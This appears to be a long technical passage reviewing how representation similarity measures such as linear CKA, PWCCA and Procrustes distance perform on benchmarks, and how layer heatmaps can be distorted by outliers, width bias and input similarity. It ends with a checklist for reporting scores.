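Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two ideas from the evaluation of statistical tests. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They compared linear CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance, after dividing each centred activation matrix by its norm to remove the effect of overall scale.

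The first test of specificity used pairs of BERT models, early Transformer language models with 12 layers of 768 neurons, that differed only in their random starting weights. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same model. Procrustes distance placed the two seventh layers closer together only when the layers compared within one model were at least four or five apart.

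To test sensitivity, they took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They then trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With all components in place, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once the reduced layer was farther from the original than the same layer of a model with different starting weights was.

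| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

With CKA, the change became detectable only when about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The order follows from how each measure weights the components. For a layer and a copy that keeps only its k largest components, the formulas reduce to

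- linear CKA: √(Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²)
- the cosine in angular Procrustes distance: √(Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ)
- the mean squared canonical correlation, averaged over the original's p components: k/p.

The earlier example has one component with variance 10 and ten components with variance 1. If we delete the ten small components, the CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.95, while the Procrustes cosine is 0.71 and the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.09.

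### Comparing distances with accuracy

Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into a numerical benchmark. From a collection of representations, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. For each of the others, they used the measure being tested to compute its distance from the reference, and they also computed the difference in accuracy. The rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences shows how well the measure tracks performance on that task.

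| What varied | Behaviour | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights (BERT) | Classifying film reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Layer and starting weights (BERT) | Matching questions to answers | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Deleted components and starting weights (BERT) | Classifying film reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Misleading word overlap | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
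| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Layer and starting weights (image networks) | Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 0.507 | 0.485 | – |
| Layer and starting weights (image networks) | Classifying house numbers | 0.372 | 0.363 | – |
| Starting weights (image networks) | Classifying corrupted images | 0.057 | 0.060 | – |

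PWCCA has no scores for the image networks because there were fewer examples than neurons. The last row takes its values from the paper's appendix because the paper's summary table puts some of them in the wrong columns.

Of the three measures, CKA does best when representations differ mainly in depth and worst when they differ mainly in deleted components. Procrustes distance is always the best or close to it. Its average over the six language rows is slightly higher than the others (0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA). None of the three works well in the rows for antonyms, numerical reasoning and corrupted images.

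The word-overlap test in the table is the most informative about small differences. It uses 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs of sentences that share most of their words without one following from the other. All three measures predicted some of this variation using only activations on ordinary sentences.

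CKA's weakness here was mostly in the later layers. In layers 6 and 7 it had the highest correlation of the three, at 0.64 and 0.66, though by tiny margins. In the last layer its correlation fell to 0.19, compared with 0.57 for PWCCA. Fine-tuning may concentrate the last layer's variance in a few directions that separate the answer classes. All 100 models would share those directions, and the differences that matter would lie in components that barely affect CKA.

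This result also complicates the specificity test, which counted any sensitivity to the random seed as an error. Changing the seed can change how a network behaves on unusual inputs, and a measure completely insensitive to the seed would not detect this.

### The ReSi benchmark

The ReSi benchmark, which Islam and colleagues used to evaluate MKA, combines both kinds of criterion on a larger scale. It has six tests and covers 24 measures, seven datasets and 14 architectures, of which seven are for images, three for language and four for graphs (sets of items connected by links).

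- **Accuracy:** do networks with similar representations have similar accuracy?
- **Outputs:** do they make similar predictions for individual examples?
- **Random labels:** can the measure separate networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on partly or wholly random ones?
- **Shortcuts:** can it separate networks by how reliably an artificial clue in their training data gave away the label?
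- **Augmentation:** can it separate networks by how much their training data had been altered to make them more robust?
- **Layer order:** does similarity within a network fall as layers get farther apart?

The accuracy and output tests use ten networks that differ only in their random seed. The tests on labels, shortcuts and augmentation use groups of five networks. All tests except the one on layer order compare only the last hidden layer.

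Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures on every combination of test, dataset and architecture. Overall, linear CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. No measure came first in all three domains, and the ranks of most measures varied widely between tests. Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of nearest neighbours two layers share by the number found in either, was the best measure for images. Neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

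Distance correlation, the recommended runner-up for language, is closely related to CKA. Its square is the cosine between two centred tables of ordinary rather than squared distances, so it gives less weight to examples that lie far apart.

They also report detailed results for a few networks. In each cell below, the first number is for BERT on film reviews and the second is for ResNet18, an image network, on 100 classes of photographs.

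| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Outputs | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
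| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

The rows for accuracy, outputs and layer order contain rank correlations. The other three contain the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pair within a group scores higher than every pair from different groups. Random scores would give an area of roughly the share of pairs that lie within a group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five groups.

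On ResNet18, CKA matches or beats the other three measures on every test but one, but it ranks eighth for images overall, so a comparison based on a single network can be misleading. The accuracy test is hard for every measure, which isn't surprising, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on entirely different examples.

ReSi also shows how much normalisation alone can change the outcome. It includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first divide each centred activation matrix by its norm. For one graph network, the normalised version had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output, and the unnormalised version had −0.18. But when the task was to identify BERT models trained on random labels, the normalised version scored 0.49 and the unnormalised version 0.86. Presumably, training on random labels changes the overall size of BERT's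 activations, which the normalised version ignores, as CKA does.

### Recurrent networks that solve the same task

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, carrying its activations forward. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked whether recurrent networks with different designs arrive at the same solution. They trained every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three widths and four regularisation strengths, with 30 random seeds each. This gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: remembering three binary inputs, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one noisy signal while ignoring another.

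The networks had low error on their tasks, but SVCCA grouped them by architecture and activation function. CKA gave a similar grouping.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared how the networks computed their answers. They searched each network for fixed points, which are states that it stays in (or leaves only very slowly) while its input is constant. For the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three binary values, along with unstable ones that steered its activity from one memory to another. The arrangement of these points was much the same in all the architectures. In the signal-adding task, however, it still depended on the activation function. They left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10% of the total.

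A low CKA between two different architectures is weak evidence that they compute different things, because the networks could solve the task in the same way but arrange their states in different shapes. If so, the low score is a failure when we want to know whether the networks share a solution, though it may be correct when we want to compare the distances between states.

In their most striking example, a network trained on the signal-adding task could be more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with a different activation function. They present this as a warning about both SVCCA and CKA, but demonstrate it only with SVCCA.

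### CKA and Procrustes distance as training objectives

Another way to compare two measures is to train networks to maximise similarity according to each and see which networks turn out better. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge distillation in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*. They aligned the middle layers of a six-layer BERT student with those of a 24-layer BERT teacher, using either 1 − CKA or Procrustes distance as a penalty. In the full version, the student also learned from the correct labels and the teacher's outputs.

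| Training signal | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Entailment (RTE) | Paraphrase (MRPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| The same, plus CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| The same, plus Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| Teacher's outputs and CKA, no labels | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| Teacher's outputs and Procrustes, no labels | 51.0 | 63.4 | 79.1 |

The first column is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in per cent. Procrustes distance leads on all three tasks by 1.1 to 2.9 points when training includes labels, but CKA leads on all three by 1.0 to 2.0 points without them. Bhattarai and colleagues emphasise the results with labels and conclude that Procrustes distance is better, but a clearly better measure should keep its lead when one other training signal is removed. Some of the gaps are also very small. The RTE figures are consistent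 with a test set of 277 examples, which would make the 1.1-point gap a difference of three answers. The significance tests compare each student with a fine-tuned baseline, not CKA with Procrustes distance.

A second experiment distilled a language model with 13 billion parameters into one with 1.3 billion and measured how much the smaller model's answers to instructions overlapped with reference answers. Models distilled with Procrustes distance scored 11.11, 17.59 and 8.33 on three sets of instructions, and those distilled with CKA scored 11.00, 17.57 and 8.30. These differences were consistent over five random seeds but are too small to matter much in practice. The reported gain of up to two points for Procrustes distance is over methods that use only the teacher's outputs, and CKA achieves nearly all of it.

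Bhattarai and colleagues also prove that a nearly perfect CKA score does not guarantee that a layer's geometry is preserved. Their proof replaces the teacher's Gram matrix K with (1 − ε)K + ε**11**ᵀ, which is the result of shrinking all of the teacher's activations by the same factor and adding one neuron with a constant output. Centring removes the constant and normalisation removes the shrinkage, so CKA should be 1. This still counts as a change of geometry because they define geometry by dot products measured from the origin, which the constant neuron changes.

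Their synthetic experiment is stronger evidence. The teacher was a set of 22,026 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all at right angles to one another. They adjusted a set of 500-dimensional student vectors to minimise each penalty and estimated how many remained nearly perpendicular. Procrustes distance kept many more than CKA did, and with CKA the number fell even as the penalty approached zero. They optimised only 256 vectors at a time, which may partly explain the result. By the noise formula for unequal widths, a completely random student would already have a plug-in CKA of about 0.73 with this teacher in a batch of that size.

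### Which criterion favours which measure

Most of these results depend on which of a layer's principal components contain the relevant difference. Moving to another depth usually changes the largest components, so linear CKA does well when the criterion is depth. Noise from new starting weights lies mostly in small components, which barely affect CKA. For the same reason, CKA does worse when the criterion depends on small components, as with deleted components or unusual behaviour in a fine-tuned model's last layer. PWCCA does best on those tests because it gives small components more weight, but this also makes it more sensitive to their noise. Procrustes distance weights components by their variance rather than by the square of their variance, as linear CKA does, which is probably why it seldom comes first or last.

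Sample size affects the CCA family's results more than the criterion does. These measures matched layers well only in the Transformers, where examples far outnumbered neurons.

Neighbour-based measures do well when a network's output depends on which examples lie close together, because they ignore the large distances that dominate linear CKA. This may explain their results on images and graphs. ReSi doesn't test this explanation, which also doesn't account for CKA ranking first for language.

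For a new study, repeating a small version of the test by Ding and colleagues is therefore safer than relying on a general ranking. We can take a few of our own networks, alter them in the way we want to detect, and check that the score changes more than it does between two random seeds.

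## What layer-by-layer CKA heatmaps have shown and what distorts them

Researchers usually compute a CKA score for every pair of layers and plot the results as a heatmap, rather than publishing a single score. The best-known findings about CKA, and much of the criticism of it, come from these heatmaps.

### How to read a heatmap

The rows and columns of a CKA heatmap list the layers from input to output, and the colour of each cell gives the CKA of one pair of layers. If both axes show the same network, the diagonal is 1 and the two halves mirror each other, so a network of 60 layers gives 1,770 distinct scores off the diagonal. When the representation changes gradually with depth, the scores fall with distance from the diagonal. A bright square along the diagonal indicates a run of layers that resemble one another, and a sharp edge indicates an abrupt change between neighbours. If the axes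 show two different networks, the diagonal need not be bright, so a bright diagonal is evidence that layers at the same depth correspond.

Colour scales can mislead when they differ between heatmaps. When Kornblith and colleagues plotted several measures side by side, the brightest colour meant about 0.5 for CCA and about 0.9 for linear CKA. A heatmap also depends on what counts as a layer. Some studies record activations before and after each small operation, so the heatmap of a 164-layer network can have 500 rows or more.

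### Depth, residual connections and width

Kornblith and colleagues tested the effect of extra depth by repeating the layers of a small convolutional network two, four or eight times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.1% for the original to 95.0% at double depth, then fell to 93.2% at four times and 91.9% at eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one under CKA. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. In the shallower networks the classifier improved from layer to layer, but in the deepest one it stopped improving less than halfway through. Because the classifiers don't depend on CKA, they are good evidence that the later layers added little.

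The heatmap of a 62-layer residual network (ResNet) instead showed a grid. A ResNet consists of blocks that each add their output to their input. Because each addition carries the earlier activations forward, activations recorded just after an addition resembled those after other additions, but did not resemble those from inside the blocks. Plotting the two kinds of layer separately removes the grid, so the pattern mostly reflects where the activations were recorded.

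Heatmaps comparing networks of different depths suggested that the extra layers of a deeper network fit between the layers of the shallower one. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones.

The width experiment compared networks with 4 to 4,096 channels per layer, trained from different random initial weights. As width increased, CKA between networks of the same width approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths for early layers than for later ones. Morcos and colleagues had reported the same trend with CCA.

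Plug-in CKA is biased upward for wide layers, which could produce a trend like this. If we count each channel at each position on an 8-by-8 grid as a separate neuron, 4,096 channels become 262,144 neurons, and two layers of noise that wide have a CKA of 0.96 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. No one seems to have published a rerun of the experiment with debiased CKA.

The bias grows with the width of either layer, so it should make a narrow network look more similar to a 4,096-channel network than to another narrow one. Kornblith and colleagues generally found the opposite in their original results. The bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though it may well have raised the scores of the widest networks. There is also reason to expect a real effect, at least before training, because each entry of a wide layer's Gram matrix sums over so many neurons that the differences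 between random starting weights largely average out.

### Block structure

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) later used debiased CKA and found a large exception to the rule that wider networks are more alike. For *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, they trained two series of ResNets on CIFAR-10. The first had the standard width and depths from 32 to 164 layers. The second had depths from 14 to 38 layers and widths up to ten times the standard. They trained ten networks of each size from different seeds and computed minibatch CKA from ten passes through the test images.

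The small networks showed the familiar grid. As the networks got wider or deeper, a large, almost uniform bright square appeared, mostly in the last two of the networks' three stages. Nguyen and colleagues called it the block structure. Its size and position varied between seeds, but it appeared in every training run, and also in networks without residual connections. It seems to depend on the size of the network relative to its training data, because narrower networks also developed blocks when they had fewer training images.

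Although the uniform region in the eight-times-deeper network had been a sign of poor accuracy, the 164-layer ResNet with a block structure reached 94.4%, compared with 94.0% for the 44-layer one. But the layers inside a block structure contributed little. Classifiers trained on successive layers within it hardly improved, and Nguyen and colleagues could delete residual blocks from the middle stage with little loss of accuracy. Similar deletions did more harm in networks without a block structure.

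The bright square appears because CKA weights components by their variance. Inside the block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance and was nearly the same from layer to layer. When one component accounts for nearly all of the variance in both layers, CKA is approximately the squared correlation between their first components. Removing that component almost eliminated the bright square. The layers in the block still computed something, since they set about as many activations to zero as layers elsewhere did. A score near 1 between two of them shows that they share one dominant component, but provides very little evidence about whether their other components are similar.

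For small networks, the heatmap between two seeds looked much like the heatmap within one network. For large networks, the layers outside the blocks were still somewhat similar between seeds, but the layers inside them were highly dissimilar. This shows that greater width doesn't always make networks more alike, but it doesn't refute the 2019 width result, which came from a different architecture.

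### A few images behind the block

The dominant component, though strong, differs between seeds, and so do the images that lie furthest along it. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, measured how far each test image lies along this component. In networks with a block structure, most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images were the same throughout the block. In one 164-layer ResNet they all had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained from a different seed, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on microscope images of tissue, the dominant images had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. Networks without a block structure had no such group of images.

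To check that background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. The network that favoured blue backgrounds responded more strongly to solid blue than to the photographs, and only weakly to solid white, while the network that favoured white did the reverse.

They then removed the most dominant images and recomputed the heatmaps. Without the top 10%, the block disappeared in all three of the 164-layer networks they examined. In one of them, removing the top 1% (100 of the 10,000 test images) was enough.

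A rough calculation shows how so few images can have this effect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have activations ten times as long as usual, all pointing in the same direction, and the remaining variation is spread evenly over 50 other directions. The 100 images account for about half of the variance. But CKA depends on the squared variance in each direction, and the 100 images account for 98% of the sum of those squares.

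| What two layers have in common | CKA |
|---|---|
| The same 100 dominant images, with everything else unrelated | 0.98 |
| Everything except which 100 images are dominant | 0.02 |

The first row resembles a comparison of two layers in one network's block, and the second could describe the same layer in two networks with different seeds. So the low scores between seeds don't prove that the networks represent ordinary images differently.

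Switching to another kernel helps only partly. RBF and cosine kernels gave fainter blocks than the dot product, but every kernel Nguyen and colleagues tried was sensitive to the dominant images. Removing those images eliminated the blocks in every case.

A heatmap can also look settled while the network is still changing. In a 110-layer ResNet trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the heatmap hardly changed after epoch 20, but the dominant images and the representations themselves kept changing until much later.

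The block structure isn't necessary for good accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a layer's first principal component accounted for more than 20% of the layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the blocks, as we would expect if background colour causes them.

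They argue that the block structure reflects real properties of the dataset and not noise. That seems right, and in this sense CKA isn't malfunctioning. But a bright square may depend on 1% of the images, so it can be misleading to read it as describing all of them.

### Moving some of the examples

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far this sensitivity goes. Take a centred layer X and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the examples where they are and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

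ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √γ,

where m is the mean activation of the unmoved examples in X, E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of all the activations in X, and γ is the participation ratio of X.

We can derive the limit in a few steps.

1. When c is very large, almost all the variation in the copy comes from whether an example moved. The copy therefore acts like a single neuron with one value for moved examples and another for unmoved ones.
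2. Let w be that neuron's centred column of activations, with the two values one unit apart. Its squared length is nρ(1 − ρ), so CKA approaches wᵀKw/(‖K‖_F × nρ(1 − ρ)).
3. X is centred, so the moved examples sum to −nρm. This gives wᵀKw = n²ρ²‖m‖².
4. By the definition of the participation ratio, ‖K‖_F = n × E‖x‖²/√γ. Substituting both results gives the formula.

In the example of the four photographs, if we move the two dark ones far away, the bright ones have their mean at (0.5, 0.5), so ‖m‖² is 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, E‖x‖² = 1 and γ = 2, the limit is 0.707, which is the first layer's CKA with the brightness neuron. If we move the two trucks instead, the mean of the cats is zero, so the limit is also zero, which matches the score of the cat-or-truck neuron.

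The theorem also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 examples and a participation ratio of 50, moving one typical example far enough brings CKA down to about 0.0007. However, the outlier must be nearly 40 times as far from the average as a typical example before CKA falls even to 0.71.

Davari and colleagues point out that such a move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. The move can also leave two classes separable by the same boundary with the same margin.

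They first tested this on artificial data, with 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes. As they moved one cube away, linear CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2. The formula implies that it should level off at about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell, except at the narrowest bandwidth, 0.2 times the median distance.

A more realistic test used a trained network's last hidden layer and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Shifting the representations of one class in a direction that crossed no class boundary brought CKA between the original and shifted representations close to zero, although a single linear classifier could still label over 90% of the images correctly in both. Moving one image's representation also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to move much farther.

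### Heatmaps made to order

Davari and colleagues then asked whether they could give a trained network any heatmap they liked. They continued training it with one objective that kept its outputs close to those of the original network and another that pushed its heatmap towards a chosen target. Whenever accuracy on validation images dropped too far, the procedure reduced the weight of the heatmap objective. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

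| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also produced heatmaps in the shapes of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, from networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. The shapes were recognisable but not exact, because the procedure prioritised accuracy.

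In another experiment on the block structure, wider versions of a 34-layer ResNet were trained and their heatmaps were pushed towards that of the standard-width network. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times the standard width, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, and found that a group of images from a single class had moved far from the rest. This is much the same change as the theorem describes, although nothing in the training specified how to reach the target.

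### How much of this counts against CKA

One good reply to these results is that the altered networks' internal representations did change, and CKA is meant to respond to changes in the distances between examples even when those changes don't affect classification. A changed heatmap with unchanged accuracy therefore isn't an error in itself.

Producing the goblin also took special training to shape the network's heatmap, which ordinary training doesn't do. Davari and colleagues write that they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications.

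This defence is weaker for outliers, because the dominant images in large ResNets arose without interference. So I would separate two uses of CKA.

CKA comparisons are fairly safe between networks that the same team trained by the same procedure, once someone has checked for dominant examples. They are riskier for downloaded models with an unknown training history, a case Davari and colleagues specifically caution about. A heatmap alone doesn't show what the layers do in either case. A well-trained network can have very similar first and last layers, so a bright cell far from the diagonal doesn't prove that the layers in between are useless.

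### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two layers can also score highly because they process the same images. If two photographs have almost the same pixels, nearly any network will give them similar activations, even before training. Both Gram matrices therefore partly reflect the similarities between the inputs, and this shared part raises CKA whatever the networks have learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the similarity matrices of different networks correlate strongly with the similarity matrix of the inputs, especially in shallow layers.

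Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA scores in both comparisons, but their filters looked completely different, and the layers weren't equally useful to classifiers trained on them. Similarity inherited from the inputs likely explains the high scores, although the experiment didn't test this. It can't explain every high score in early layers, because Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones.

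The correction proposed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* is to regress the input similarities out of both tables before comparing them. Let G be the centred Gram matrix of the raw inputs. In the simplest version, we find the multiple of G that best fits K and subtract it, do the same for L, and take the cosine between the two remainders. If r is the CKA of the two layers, and a and b are their CKA scores with the inputs, the result is

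(r − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

which has the same form as a partial correlation. Suppose both layers have a CKA of 0.7 with the inputs. A score of 0.5 between them then falls to 0.02, because the inputs alone would lead us to expect 0.49. A score of 0.8 falls only to 0.61.

According to the paper, the corrected scores distinguish networks that have learned similar things from random ones. They also detect small changes to a model across tasks in different domains, where earlier measures fail.

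Whether to apply the correction depends on whether we want to know what the layers share beyond their inputs. Two layers that both preserve the distances between raw images do represent the same images as similar, and the correction removes this real agreement. It removes only the part of each table proportional to G. If two untrained networks distort the pixel distances in the same way, that shared distortion remains, so an untrained network is still a useful control.

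### Two recent uses on language models

*RL's Razor*, from September 2025, examines whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning disturbs a language model's existing representations more when it learns a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards its own successful answers. The comparison used random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new task, as input to the original model and to fine-tuned versions with similar accuracy on that task. The similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

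The plot's caption calls the measure CKA, but the scores are CKNNA, the variant that keeps only near neighbours. The description of the experiment mentions no debiasing, check for outliers or shuffled baseline. Bias from width is not a serious concern, because fine-tuning doesn't change a model's width and both methods used the same paragraphs. Outliers are harder to rule out, because CKNNA still multiplies dot products, so a few paragraphs with very long activation vectors could dominate the score if they are neighbours of one another. Recomputing the two scores without those paragraphs would show whether they do.

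The paper links the lower similarity to forgetting, since the supervised models also lost more of their earlier abilities. Its smaller experiment, on images of digits and clothing, suggests the link is loose. The size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%.

Wang and colleagues took more precautions in their 2026 comparison of a language model with an image model. They clipped extreme activations at the 95th percentile and scaled each example to unit length, which makes it harder for a few huge activations to dominate. They also showed that debiased CKA was necessary here, because adding random noise to the activations could raise the plug-in CKA score. In addition to the control with shuffled pairs, they repeated the main comparisons with nearest-neighbour overlap.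 Averaging over the generated text scored higher than the best single token on both measures, with 0.41 versus 0.29 on debiased CKA and 0.15 versus 0.09 on overlap.

Shared inputs are less of a problem in this design because one model receives text and the other images. However, one of the precautions, limiting extreme values neuron by neuron, depends on the choice of axes, so the procedure as a whole is no longer invariant to rotation.

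### Checks before reporting a score

- Give the number of examples, the width of each layer and the estimator. For convolutional layers, say whether each grid position counts as a neuron.
- Use debiased CKA, and report what shuffled pairs score.
- Report how much of each layer's variance the first principal component explains. If it is a large share, recompute the score without that component.
- Remove the 1% and then the 10% of examples that lie farthest along the first component, and see whether the pattern survives.
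- Compare each layer with the raw inputs and with an untrained network of the same design.
- Repeat the analysis with several random seeds, and use one colour scale for all the heatmaps.
- Add a measure that weights the components differently, such as Procrustes distance or nearest-neighbour overlap.
- Before calling layers redundant, train classifiers on them or delete them and measure the accuracy.
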